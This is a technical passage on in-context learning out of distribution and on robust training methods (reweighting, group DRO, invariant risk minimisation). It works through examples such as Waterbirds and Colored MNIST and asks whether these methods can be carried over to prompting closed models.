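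Wang and colleagues also explain why success with abstract labels is weak evidence of learning a new task, because a model can attach new labels to a familiar distinction without being able to learn a new one. They trained models to apply a linear function to the input, then find a demonstration with a similar result and copy its label. Only the model trained on the widest range of labels could handle unfamiliar ones, which suggests that copying labels from the context is itself a skill acquired in pretraining. When they replaced the linear function with a quadratic one, that model did no better than the others, even though the right label was very likely to be somewhere in the prompt.

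### How much pretraining has to cover

*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* reports a more encouraging result from experiments with linear functions of ten numbers. Each function's ten weights form a vector of fixed length, so only the vector's direction varies. The researchers trained each model on directions within a certain angle of a fixed one. Models trained with angles up to about 120° did well only on directions like those in training. Models trained with larger angles did well on every direction, including those left out of training. When the outputs were noisy, this change occurred at about 135°.

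These models went beyond their pretraining in the sense that they outperformed the ideal predictor for the pretraining functions when tested on functions from the excluded region. That predictor would do badly there because it would never predict a function from that region. The tradeoff was that the general-purpose models lacked an advantage of models trained on a narrow range of directions, which beat least squares on short prompts from that range.

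The excluded region is smaller than the angles suggest. In ten dimensions, about 94% of all directions lie within 120° of a given one, and more than 99% lie within 135°. The models did more than fill small gaps, since an excluded function could be as much as 60° from the nearest one in training, but they had still trained on nearly all directions. Every function was also linear, so the result is compatible with that of Wang and colleagues, because a model can extend a kind of function seen in training to new cases and still fail on a different kind.

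In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove a related result, again for one layer of linear attention. If some pretraining functions depend only on the first of two inputs and the rest depend only on the second, the trained model can also handle functions that depend on both when prompts are long enough, although none appeared in training. A model trained only on functions of the first input ignores the second.

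In the general version, the pretraining weights come from two or more separate subspaces, or sets of directions, and the test weights come from any subspace that combines them. The error then falls to the level of the noise in the outputs. If pretraining covered a single subspace with r dimensions and the test subspace is tilted away from it by an angle θ, the error is r sin²θ plus the noise, however long the prompt is. At a tilt of 45°, the r sin²θ term is half its maximum. The inputs have the same distribution throughout, so the theorem does not cover the input shifts on which the models of Zhang's group did poorly.

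Kwon and colleagues trained a small GPT-2-style model on multiples of each of three cosine waves separately, and it could handle mixtures of the three, as the theorem predicts. They suggest that apparent out-of-distribution ability often arises because the test task is a combination of tasks in the pretraining data.

This can't be a general rule for deeper models, because the models trained within 15° of one direction failed outside that range. Even a cone that narrow contains ten directions that can be combined to produce any other, so by this rule the models should have worked everywhere. Wang and colleagues also tested their mixed model, which had trained on both linear and quadratic functions, on sums of the two. It did only about as well as the model trained on neural networks alone, which looks more like selecting one kind of function than combining them. None of this work predicts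 when a large language model will combine things it has learned and when it will select one of them.

The newest theory concerns unfamiliar inputs rather than unfamiliar functions. In *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse one layer of softmax attention, the kind used in real transformers. It divides a fixed total of attention among the demonstrations. The inputs come from a short list of features, represented by vectors at right angles to each other, and each feature appears equally often in every prompt. The trained model answers by finding the demonstrations that share the query's feature and copying their output.

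At test time, a new list of features replaces the old one. The model compares the new features using what it learned about the old ones. Its error depends on how strongly the query's feature still matches itself in this comparison, and how much it resembles the other features in the prompt. A slight change in the features does little harm. But the model spreads its attention evenly over all the features if the new features are orthogonal to all the old ones, or if the query is an equal blend of all the old features. The query then no longer affects the answer, which Deng and colleagues describe as no better than random guessing. The equal blend lies within the space the old features span, so when the inputs shift, the model can fail even if they only combine familiar features.

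### What toy models can say about language models

Garg and colleagues say it is still unclear how far large language models learn from their prompts in this way. The toy models were trained on only one or a few kinds of function, whereas a language model's pretraining text contains a vast range of tasks. If combining or selecting familiar tasks is enough for most practical purposes, a prompted model could be robust without being able to learn anything truly new. But that robustness would come from broad pretraining and would fail outside what the pretraining covered. The artificial-language experiments of Ghosh and colleagues are consistent with this, since prompting did worst on tokens that had almost never appeared in the model's training.

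Wang and colleagues tested language models directly. They built a rule that assigned each word one of ten labels, based on the lists of numbers Llama-3-8B uses to represent words. When prompted with examples of the rule, the model scored close to the 10% expected from guessing. It did much better when words recurred with the same labels, so that it only had to look up an earlier answer.

This result may reflect the task's difficulty more than its novelty. The rule used 30 of the 4,096 numbers that represent each word, so it had 300 unknown weights, and nothing in ordinary text would train a model to single out those 30 numbers. As a control, Wang and colleagues showed that a GPT-2-style model could do the task after training on it, but in that test each word was represented by only 20 numbers.

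Another of their tests has the same problem. The demonstrations paired each word with an answer spelled backwards, such as its antonym, but Llama-3-8B was more likely to spell the original word backwards. Wang and colleagues take this as a preference for the more familiar task, but that task is also easier, because it takes one step instead of two. Both tests required an immediate answer, whereas a current model could write out intermediate steps or run a program to fit the rule.

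Language models can learn a variety of numerical functions from prompts, and Wang and colleagues reply that nobody can rule out similar tasks in the pretraining data. That is true, but their view is hard to refute without an independent measure of what pretraining covered, because any success can be explained by assuming that pretraining included similar tasks, and any failure by assuming that it didn't. They do limit their claim, saying that models can handle new instances of a familiar kind of task and struggle only with new kinds. For language, though, it is rarely obvious whether a task is a new kind or a new instance of a familiar one.

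The toy experiments also give little evidence on whether fine-tuning would do better. Wang and colleagues compared prompting with simple functions fitted from scratch, not with the same transformer fine-tuned on the same examples. Deng and colleagues prove that further training on the new features brings the error down to the target level, but that training uses many prompts with known answers, and a user may have only one prompt. For their experiments with real text, they trained BERT models as classifiers, so those experiments don't test prompting.

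Researchers could get better evidence by removing one kind of task from a language model's pretraining data. They could pretrain two models on the same text, but remove every example of, say, one type of puzzle and its close relatives from the second model's copy. They would have to repeat the experiment at several model sizes, since Pan's group found that only large models learned abstract labels well. They could then prompt and fine-tune both models with the same examples. If the model pretrained without the puzzle failed when prompted but succeeded when fine-tuned, that would be strong evidence that prompting owes its robustness to pretraining coverage. If prompting worked about equally well on both models, the results from toy models would be a poor guide to large models.

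A cheaper test would use an existing model with public pretraining data. Researchers could search the data for the tasks most similar to each test task and check whether accuracy falls as those similar tasks become rarer. They would need to match the test tasks for difficulty, for example by counting how many examples a fresh model needs to learn each one, because rare tasks may also be hard. They could also look for telltale errors, like the peak at 20 demonstrations. If a language model's mistakes on an unfamiliar function matched those the best-fitting familiar function would produce, that would be evidence that the model was substituting the familiar function, even without a complete record of its pretraining.

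## How reweighting, robust optimisation and invariant risk minimisation work in training

Broad pretraining is one source of robustness. A developer who can train the model can also make it more robust by changing the training objective with reweighting, distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) or invariant risk minimisation (IRM). Besides inputs and labels, these methods require some knowledge about the examples, such as which ones contradict a shortcut or which source each one came from.

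### Two rules for classifying birds

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) introduced a dataset called Waterbirds, made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, from landbirds. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land, so a model can classify most of the images correctly from the background alone. Only 56 images show a waterbird on land.

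The methods are easier to compare on a simplified version of Waterbirds with 1,000 images, 950 with the bird on the expected background and 50 with it on the unexpected one. This merges the dataset's four groups, one for each kind of bird on each background, into two. Suppose the model can learn one of two rules. The background rule ("waterbird if there is water") is right on all 950 expected images and wrong on the other 50. The shape rule uses only the bird and is wrong on 8% of the images in each group.

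ERM, or ordinary training, minimises the average loss:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x_i; θ), y_i)

Here n is the number of images, x_i is an image and y_i is its label. The model f has parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts, and ℓ is the loss on one image. Σ means a sum over all the images. Real training uses a smooth loss, but counting each mistake as a loss of 1 is enough to see which rule training selects.

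| What training minimises | Background rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| Average error (ERM) | 5% | 8% |
| Average error with equal weight on each group | 50% | 8% |
| Error in the worst group | 100% | 8% |

The background rule scores better under ERM, and the shape rule scores better under the other two objectives. The results differ only because the objectives count mistakes differently, since the images and the rules are the same in each case.

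### Reweighting

Reweighting minimises Σ q_i ℓ(f(x_i; θ), y_i), where q_i is the weight on image i and the weights add up to 1. ERM is the special case in which every weight is 1/n. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual choice as q_i = 1/(K n_k), where K is the number of groups and n_k is the number of images in image i's group. In the example, each of the 950 expected images gets a weight of 1/1,900 and each of the 50 unexpected ones gets 1/100, 19 times as much.

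One training step goes as follows:

1. The model classifies the images, and the program computes the loss on each.
2. For each image, the program computes the gradient, which shows how a small change in each parameter would change that loss.
3. It multiplies each gradient by the image's weight and adds up the results.
4. It moves the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the weighted loss.

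If the model currently follows the background, all its mistakes are on the 50 unexpected images. Those images now have half of the total weight instead of 5%, so step 4 pushes the model much harder towards a rule that gets them right. A smaller increase would have been enough, because the shape rule wins once the unexpected images have more than 8% of the total weight. They reach that share when each counts about 1.7 times as much as an expected image.

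Statisticians derive similar weights in a different way, described in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018). They divide the frequency of each kind of example in the test data by its frequency in the training data. If half of the test images have unexpected backgrounds, compared with 5% of the training images, each such training image gets a weight of 0.5/0.05 = 10 and each of the others gets 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. The weighted training loss is then an unbiased estimate of the test loss. The ratio between the weights is again 19 to 1, but this method requires the developer to know or guess the test mix.

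### Group DRO

DRO avoids a single guess about the test mix. The developer chooses a set of possible test distributions, and training minimises the loss on the worst of them. Sagawa and colleagues warn that a very broad set can produce a model that is too pessimistic, because it prepares for implausible distributions. Their method, group DRO, considers only mixtures of known groups. An average over groups can't be higher than the loss in the worst group, so the objective simplifies to

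min over θ of the largest L_g(θ)

where L_g(θ) is the average loss in group g.

Training keeps a weight q_g for each group and updates it along with the parameters. In the form that Zhai and colleagues give, one step is:

1. Measure the loss L_g in every group.
2. Multiply each q_g by exp(ν L_g), where ν is a small positive number, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
3. Divide q_g equally among the images in group g, and update the parameters as in reweighting.

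Suppose both groups start with a weight of 0.5, ν is 0.1 and the model uses the background rule. The loss is 0 on the expected images and 1 on the unexpected ones, so the program multiplies their weights by 1 and 1.105. After rescaling, the weights are 0.475 and 0.525. If the model still used the background rule after ten steps, they would be 0.27 and 0.73. Once the model has switched to the shape rule, both losses are 0.08, so both weights grow by the same factor and rescaling returns them to their previous values.

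Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which selected the group with the highest loss at each step, was unstable in some settings. Updating the group weights gradually was more stable and took less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

Fixed weights cannot always replace the updates. Sagawa and colleagues prove that suitable fixed weights exist when the loss is convex, meaning roughly that it has a single valley, but neural networks do not have convex losses. Suppose a model can have error rates in the two groups of 0% and 100%, 100% and 0%, or 60% and 60%. The last option has the lowest worst-group error. However, for any fixed weights, its weighted error is 60%, while one of the other two has a weighted error of 50% or less, so minimising the weighted error never selects it.

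### Invariant risk minimisation

IRM needs examples from several environments instead of labelled groups. Suppose a second photographer supplies images in which the background matches the bird only 80% of the time, down from 95% in the first set. The shape rule is right 92% of the time in both sets. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposes keeping only the features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment.

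They split the model into a representation Φ, which turns an image into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into an answer. R^e is the average loss in environment e. The full method has two levels:

minimise Σ R^e(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w,
on the condition that, in every environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower loss than w

The notation w ∘ Φ means applying Φ and then w. The condition forms the second level of the optimisation because checking it requires a separate minimisation in each environment.

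Suppose Φ encodes only the background, and both kinds of bird are equally common. When there is water, the best classifier gives "waterbird" a probability of 95% for the first photographer's images and 80% for the second's. No single classifier is best for both, so this representation fails the condition. A representation that encodes only shape passes, because 92% is the best probability in both environments. The test depends on probabilities, because if the classifier gave only yes-or-no answers, "waterbird if there is water" would be the best use of the background in both environments, and the background would pass too.

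Solving the two-level problem directly is hard, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty. Their practical version, IRMv1, makes Φ output the final score and fixes w at 1, so that w only multiplies the score. It then minimises

Σ [R^e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R^e(w · Φ) at w = 1)²]

The slope shows how the loss in environment e would change if the model became slightly more confident in all its predictions. A slope of zero means that the current confidence is right for that environment. The developer chooses the number λ, which sets how much the penalty counts.

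Under the standard log loss, the slope in the bird example is s(c − p_e). Here s is the size of the score, c is the confidence that it corresponds to, and p_e is how often the rule is right in environment e. Suppose the model uses the background with a confidence of 87.5%, halfway between 80% and 95%, which corresponds to a score of about 1.95. A training step then works like this:

1. In the first environment, the slope is 1.95 × (0.875 − 0.95), or about −0.146. The model is not confident enough.
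2. In the second, it is 1.95 × (0.875 − 0.80), or about +0.146. The model is too confident.
3. The program squares each slope, adds them up to get about 0.043, multiplies by λ and adds the average losses.
4. It changes the parameters of Φ to reduce the total.

Without squaring, the two slopes would cancel. That is why 87.5% is the best confidence for the pooled images even though it is wrong for each photographer. With the shape rule at a confidence of 92%, both slopes are zero and there is no penalty.

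ERM would already choose the shape rule in this example, because the background rule errs on 12.5% of an equal mix of the two environments, so the example doesn't show what IRM adds. Suppose the background matched 93% of the time in the second environment. The background rule would then err 5% and 7% of the time, and the shape rule 8% in both. The background rule would have the lower error under every weighting of the two environments, and the lower worst-environment loss. IRM would still penalise the background because its reliability varies, but the variation is so small that λ has to be nearly 70 before IRM chooses the shape rule.

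Arjovsky and colleagues tested a case like this with Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that they colored red or green. The label depended on whether the digit was below 5, but they flipped it in 25% of the images, so a model predicting from the digit alone could be right only 75% of the time. Color predicted the label better during training, matching it in 90% of images in one environment and 80% in the other, but it matched in only 10% of test images. ERM scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% on the test, while IRM scored 70.8% and 66.9%. A model given the images without color scored 73.0% on the test.

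Two environments were enough in that example, but according to *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), the guarantee for IRMv1 requires more environments than spurious features. If the background, the lighting and the camera were all spurious features that predicted the label, the developer would need at least four photographers. The guarantee also assumes a linear classifier. With too few images per environment, the penalty can be close to zero even though the model still relies on a shortcut.

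*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) points out one difficulty, which is that the theory usually concerns the true average loss in each environment, whereas a developer has only a sample. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that, under its assumptions about the data, the best invariant predictor is a stationary point of the IRM objective, where small changes in the parameters don't change the objective to a first approximation. The objective may have other stationary points, so this doesn't guarantee that training will find the best invariant predictor.

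### Why the weights can stop mattering

The bird example assumed that the model had to make mistakes on some training images. A large neural network may not have to, because it can memorise the 50 unexpected images while using the background for the other 950. Its training error is then zero in both groups, so any weighted average of the two errors and the worst-group error are also zero. The three objectives no longer distinguish this model from one that learned the shape of the birds.

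Byrd and Lipton found evidence of this in networks they trained to tell cats from dogs. They gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights had a large effect on how many test images the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights no longer had a clear effect. The effect also disappeared when 5% of the training labels were wrong, since the networks could memorise those too. Removing examples of one class, by contrast, had a lasting effect.

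Their explanation draws on theory about linear classifiers. If such a classifier can separate the training examples perfectly, prolonged training moves its boundary towards the position that leaves the widest gap between the classes. That position depends on where the closest examples are, not on the examples' weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account of the effect for deep models, including methods that learn the weights during training.

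Zhai and colleagues prove a broader result, which covers both fixed weights and weights that change during training, as in group DRO. For example, suppose a linear model with more parameters than examples is trained on a waterbird with the features (1, 0, 1) and a target score of 1, and a landbird with the features (0, 1, 1) and a target score of −1. If the parameters start at zero, every training step adds some multiple of each example's features to them. The final parameters must therefore be a(1, 0, 1) + b(0, 1, 1) for some numbers a and b. Fitting both targets requires 2a + b = 1 and a + 2b = −1, which gives a = 1 and b = −1. The parameters therefore end at (1, −1, 0) whatever the weights are, although a higher weight on the landbird changes the path they take and how quickly they get there.

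They extend this to very wide neural networks trained with a squared loss. As the width grows, the reweighted model's predictions approach those of an ERM model trained from the same starting point. The proof assumes that training continues until the model fits the examples, and that the example weights settle at positive values. For classification with the usual log loss, the corresponding result without regularisation covers only linear models.

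Sagawa and colleagues found much the same problem with group DRO. They tested it on Waterbirds, CelebA (celebrity photos, where hair color is the label and gender the spurious feature) and MultiNLI, the sentence-pair dataset also known as MNLI. In MultiNLI, words such as "never" are a shortcut for predicting that two sentences contradict each other. After long training with standard settings, both ERM and group DRO classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly, even in the worst group. On test data, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 41.1% for both methods, and on MultiNLI it was 65.7% for ERM and 66.4% for group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as similar throughout, but group DRO kept a clear advantage on Waterbirds, where it scored 76.9% and ERM 60.0%.

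Zhai's theorems don't cover IRM, because its penalty is not a weighted average of losses. But memorisation can make the penalty ineffective too. If a model gets every training image right with near-total confidence, making it more confident hardly changes the loss in any environment, so all the slopes are close to zero. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Model Agnostic Sample Reweighting for Out-of-Distribution Learning* that a large network can satisfy the training criterion of either DRO or IRM and still depend on the shortcut.

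### Comparisons with ordinary training

ERM has proved hard to beat in large comparisons. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine methods by training 45,900 networks on seven image datasets, each with several environments, such as photos, cartoons and sketches. It held out one environment at a time for testing and gave every method the same search over training settings. With settings chosen using data from the training environments, average accuracy was 67.0% for ERM, 66.0% for IRM and 65.5% for DRO. The best of the other methods reached 67.2%.

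Most of the gap between ERM and the two robust methods comes from one dataset, DomainNet, where ERM scored 41.2%, IRM 35.7% and DRO 33.7%. Without DomainNet, the averages are 71.3%, 71.1% and 70.9%. So the study is better evidence that IRM and DRO made no difference than that they lowered scores.

IRM's large advantage disappeared on Colored MNIST, one of the seven datasets. Averaged over the three possible test environments, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0%. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz instead chose settings with data from the test environment, IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. IRM could thus find a better model, but they couldn't identify the settings that would produce it using data from the training environments. A model that uses color is more accurate on that data, so choosing settings by their accuracy there defeats the purpose of the penalty. Mosbach's group had a similar problem when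 they tried to pick fine-tuned checkpoints without using HANS.

The other six datasets are a poor test for methods that target shortcuts. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that the environment in those datasets changes what the images look like, but probably not how they relate to the labels. A model trained on photos and tested on cartoons has to handle unfamiliar images, which is a different problem from a background that no longer predicts the type of bird. Their version of DRO also gave extra weight to whole environments rather than to groups such as waterbirds on land.

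Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) did include shortcuts in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*. They tested 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test sets, which covered shortcuts, rare attribute values, values missing from training, and combinations of these. In the shortcut tests, 1% of the training examples contradicted the shortcut. The table gives average accuracy in percent for a standard network, ResNet18, and three additions to it. The researchers created the shifts in the controlled datasets, while the real-world datasets contain wildlife, satellite and tumor images. RandAugment makes random changes to the training images, such as altering their colors.

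| Method | Controlled, from scratch | Controlled, pretrained | Real-world, from scratch | Real-world, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 with ERM | 62.4 | 81.5 | 53.9 | 61.6 |
| Group DRO | 63.3 | 81.2 | 48.2 | 64.4 |
| IRM | 59.8 | 80.3 | 39.5 | 57.9 |
| RandAugment | 71.5 | 85.3 | 51.9 | 68.3 |

Group DRO did better than ERM in two columns and worse in the other two, and IRM did worse in all four. Pretraining on ImageNet helped far more than either method, adding 19 points to ERM on the controlled datasets. Random changes to the images also helped in three of the four columns. Shortcuts were the hardest kind of shift, and adding other shifts to them made hardly any difference.

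The comparison is limited partly by the size of the controlled training sets, some of which had only 65 to 130 images. The 1% of counterexamples in such a set may have been a single image, which leaves reweighting and DRO very little to emphasise. For these datasets, Jeon and colleagues chose training settings using data that contained the same shortcut as the training set. This procedure hid IRM's advantage on Colored MNIST. Average accuracy over many shifts is also a poor measure of accuracy on the worst group, which group DRO tries to improve.

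### How defenders reply

Defenders of these methods usually argue that they work if the developer prevents the model from fitting every training example. The developer can use a strong L2 penalty, which adds the sum of the squared parameters to the loss and so discourages large values, or early stopping, which ends training before the model has memorised the rare groups. Both leave some mistakes, so the objective again determines which group they occur in.

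Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO had much higher worst-group accuracy than ERM on Waterbirds, both with a strong L2 penalty (84.6% against 21.3%) and with early stopping (86.0% against 6.7%). These gaps exaggerate the benefit of group DRO, because the same restrictions made ERM much worse than the 60.0% it reached with standard settings. In a separate experiment, they searched for good settings for each method, which gives a fairer comparison.

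| Dataset | Average, ERM | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, reweighting | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0 | 93.5 | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 94.9 | 92.9 | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Group DRO improved worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points and lowered average accuracy by 1 to 4. Simple reweighting, done in practice by sampling equally often from each group, produced most of the gain on the two image datasets. On MultiNLI, reweighting did slightly worse than ERM, apparently because it overemphasised the rarest group and hurt performance on the others.

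Part of the improvement on Waterbirds came from an adjustment for group size. Small groups are easier to memorise, so their training loss is a worse guide to their test loss. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant the developer chooses. In the simplified bird example, this adds 0.14C for the 50 unexpected images and 0.03C for the 950 expected ones. With a strong L2 penalty, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

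These results depend on knowing the groups at least approximately. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender in CelebA with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, group DRO still reached 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM. The Waterbirds results also benefited from balanced backgrounds in the images used to choose settings. A developer with only a few waterbirds on land in the validation data would find it harder to choose good settings.

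Zhai and colleagues prove that regularisation can work only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. If the training loss still falls below a small number ε, the predictions of a wide network trained with squared loss differ from those of ordinary ERM by at most the order of √ε. Byrd and Lipton object that, with regularisation, the effect of a weight depends on the strength of the L2 penalty or on when training stops, and there is no principled way to set either one to get the intended effect. The type of regularisation also matters, as dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not restore the effect of the weights. A strong L2 penalty did not help BERT on MultiNLI.

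Early stopping is close to normal practice when fine-tuning language models. Developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four passes over the training data. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned it to recognise paraphrases, the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes to lose their influence. The theory describes very long training, so it doesn't show that reweighting is useless in an ordinary fine-tuning run.

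A third option is to retrain only the last layer, as in linear probing, on data in which the groups are balanced. A network trained with ERM may have learned features for both the bird's shape and the background, but give the background too much influence in its final answer. Retraining the last layer may then be enough to correct the problem. The last layer has far fewer parameters than the whole network, so it is less able to memorise every example, and the balance between groups can affect the result again. Retraining it can't work if the earlier layers never learned to represent shape.

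Zhou and colleagues reweight the training examples but let a second training process choose the weights. An inner loop trains the model on the weighted examples, and an outer loop uses separate validation data to measure how much the model relies on shortcuts, then adjusts the weights. They report higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds than group DRO, without group labels for the training images. Zhai's theorem does not cover this method because it excludes weights of exactly zero, which Zhou and colleagues encourage. A weight of zero removes an example from training, and removing examples was what had a lasting effect in Byrd and Lipton's experiments.

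### How much would prompting lose?

Someone who only writes prompts cannot use any of these methods directly. One view is that this matters little if reweighting, DRO and IRM rarely beat ERM even when developers can use them as intended. Pretraining helped most in Jeon's comparison, and a prompted model has already been pretrained.

This conclusion is reasonable for shifts that nobody anticipated, which is roughly what the large comparisons measured, but it is much less convincing for a known shortcut. With labelled groups and careful settings, group DRO nearly doubled worst-group accuracy on CelebA, and a developer who cared about that group would consider losing such a method significant. The evidence for language is thinner. MultiNLI is the only text dataset in Sagawa's experiments, and the 11-point gain there was for BERT, a very small model by current standards. A larger model with broader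 pretraining might rely less on words such as "never" to begin with, leaving less for group DRO to correct.

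## The case that these methods cannot be used through a prompt

Reweighting, DRO and IRM all change how training sets a model's weights. Someone who writes a prompt uses weights that the developer has already set. The case against transferring the methods to prompting builds on this fact in four steps:

1. Each method chooses the parameters θ that minimise an objective over a set of labelled examples. The example weights, group weights or penalty are part of that objective.
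2. By the time a user writes a prompt, θ has its final value, and nothing in the prompt changes it.
3. The model takes in the demonstrations as text. No program compares its guesses about their labels with the actual labels, so there is no loss, no gradient and no training step.
4. The objective therefore has no way to affect the answer.

Training with example weights q produces parameters θ(q), and the model's answer to a query x is f(x; θ(q)). A prompted model's answer is f(x; C, θ), where C is the demonstrations. This expression does not include q, so the user has no input for giving one review 19 times the weight of another.

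The second and third steps are not in dispute. *Learning without training* (2025), a paper about what happens inside a model as it processes a prompt, takes as given that prompting involves no explicit gradient updates. The fourth step is more doubtful, because a model might internally do something equivalent to a training step.

### Three requirements

The methods need adjustable parameters, labelled data that cover the groups or environments, and access to gradients. A user may have only some of these. A clinic with a downloaded model and 16 labelled records has weights and gradients but too little data. A company with 10,000 reviews sorted by group has the data, but it cannot access weights or gradients if it can use the model only through a chat window.

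| Method | What it adjusts | Labelled data | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | The model's weights | Examples from every group, with group labels or an estimate of the test mix | Each example's gradient, multiplied by its weight |
| Group DRO | The model's weights and the group weights | A group label on every example, and enough examples to estimate each group's loss | The same, with new multipliers at every step |
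| IRM | The representation | Examples from at least two environments, with a record of which came from where | Gradients of the average loss and of the penalty |

The data have to come from the user in every case. The other two requirements depend on what access the model's owner allows.

| Access | What the user can adjust | Control over gradients | Reweighting | Group DRO | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
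| Text interface | Only the prompt | None | No | No | No |
| Hosted fine-tuning with the provider's loss | Weights | Indirect, through the choice of examples | Yes, by copying examples | Roughly, with a series of short jobs | No |
| Hosted training with the user's own loss | Weights | Through the loss | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open weights on the user's hardware | Weights | Full | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Cotta and Maddison (2024) point out in *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models* that only a few well-resourced corporations can afford to train or even fine-tune frontier models. Everyone else depends on the access those companies offer, which for many of the strongest models is only a text interface.

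OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model have been unable to start since May 7, 2026, and nobody can create a new job from January 6, 2027. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide lists only o4-mini, which the company scheduled for shutdown in October 2026. The only Anthropic model in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* is Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024. Google appears to offer more models for fine-tuning. Its list included Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, according to StreamingMeme's *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026).

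Even when users can fine-tune a closed model, the provider usually fixes the objective. Google Cloud describes supervised tuning as adjusting the weights to minimise the difference between predictions and labels, which is ordinary ERM. Users can still reweight the data by uploading extra copies of rare examples. They can also run a crude form of group DRO by running a short job, measuring the loss in each group, changing the mix of examples and running another job. They cannot use IRM, because no mix of examples reproduces its penalty.

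Some services let users write their own loss. Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* describes one in which the user supplies a function that takes the data and the model's log-probabilities and returns a loss. A similar service from Fireworks runs this function on the user's machine and sends the gradients to the computers that hold the model, using about 1.5 times the usual computation. Such a function should be enough for all three methods, including IRMv1, whose penalty depends only on the probabilities of the labels in a task with two labels.

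Many users cannot apply the three methods because their model is closed and they can reach it only through a text interface. Those willing to use an open model can train it with any of the three, though it may be weaker and therefore less accurate.

### Too few examples to weight

Even if a user could attach weights to demonstrations, the prompt might contain few or no examples that contradict a shortcut. If 5% of the available reviews contradict it, 16 random demonstrations contain 0.8 such reviews on average. The chance that they contain none, which leaves nothing to upweight, is 0.95¹⁶, or 44%. The chance of exactly one is 37%, and the chance of two or more is 19%.

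Group DRO would have more trouble, because it needs a loss for every group. In the director example, positive reviews without the name and negative reviews with it each make up 2.5% of the total. Only about 11% of random 16-review prompts contain at least one of each.

A single counterexample also provides little information. To make it count as much as the other 15 reviews together, the user would have to give it half the total weight, so half of the result would depend on one reviewer. Uneven weights make an average less precise, and statisticians measure this loss with the effective sample size, 1/Σq_i², which is the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same precision. Here it is 3.75, so the 16 reviews would give an average about as precise as four equally weighted ones.

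IRM needs evidence that a feature is less reliable in one environment than in another. Suppose eight demonstrations come from a site where the director's name matches the label 95% of the time, and eight from a site where it matches 80% of the time. In about 30% of such prompts, the number of demonstrations where the name doesn't match the label is no higher in the second eight than in the first, so the demonstrations give no evidence that the name is less reliable at the second site.

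These calculations assume that the user picks demonstrations at random. A user with many labelled reviews can deliberately include several counterexamples and use more than 16 demonstrations. The shortage of counterexamples is serious for people who have only a few labelled examples or can't tell which ones are counterexamples. But they would also struggle to use group DRO in fine-tuning, so the problem isn't really specific to prompting.

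### Why repeating a demonstration is not weighting it

In training, including fifteen copies of an example has exactly the same effect as giving it fifteen times the weight, because the copies produce identical gradients that add up. A natural way to try this in a prompt is to include fifteen copies of the one counterexample to balance the fifteen other reviews.

Repeating a demonstration to give it more weight would work in one idealised case, a single attention layer that ignored the order of the prompt. Fifteen copies would then get fifteen times as much attention as one copy, relative to everything else. But real models have many layers and keep track of order, so the copies also interact with the rest of the prompt and with each other. A model can predict the label of the second copy by copying it from the first, without using the content of the review. The repetition may therefore lead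 the model to predict more repetition without giving more weight to reviews of this kind.

The user also has to decide where to put the copies. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) gave LLaMA-7B the same eight news articles as demonstrations in ten different orders, and its output probabilities varied with the order. Gradient descent on the whole set gives the same result in any order, because it adds up the gradients. Ghosh's group found that prompted models did worse when the same strings appeared repeatedly, which is more direct evidence that repetition does not act like extra training.

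### The representation that IRM would train

IRM adjusts a representation Φ until one classifier is optimal in every environment. In a prompted model, the layers that turn text into features are fixed, so the user can perhaps measure the IRMv1 objective but cannot train the model to reduce it. In the bird example, a model that uses the background with 87.5% confidence has a penalty of 0.043λ. Raising λ increases this penalty but does not reduce the model's use of the background.

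A prompt affects the features that the model computes for a query, because they depend on the preceding text, but the rule that turns text into features stays fixed. A user might find a prompt with a lower penalty by searching over prompts, but this search can reach only the features that the existing weights can produce.

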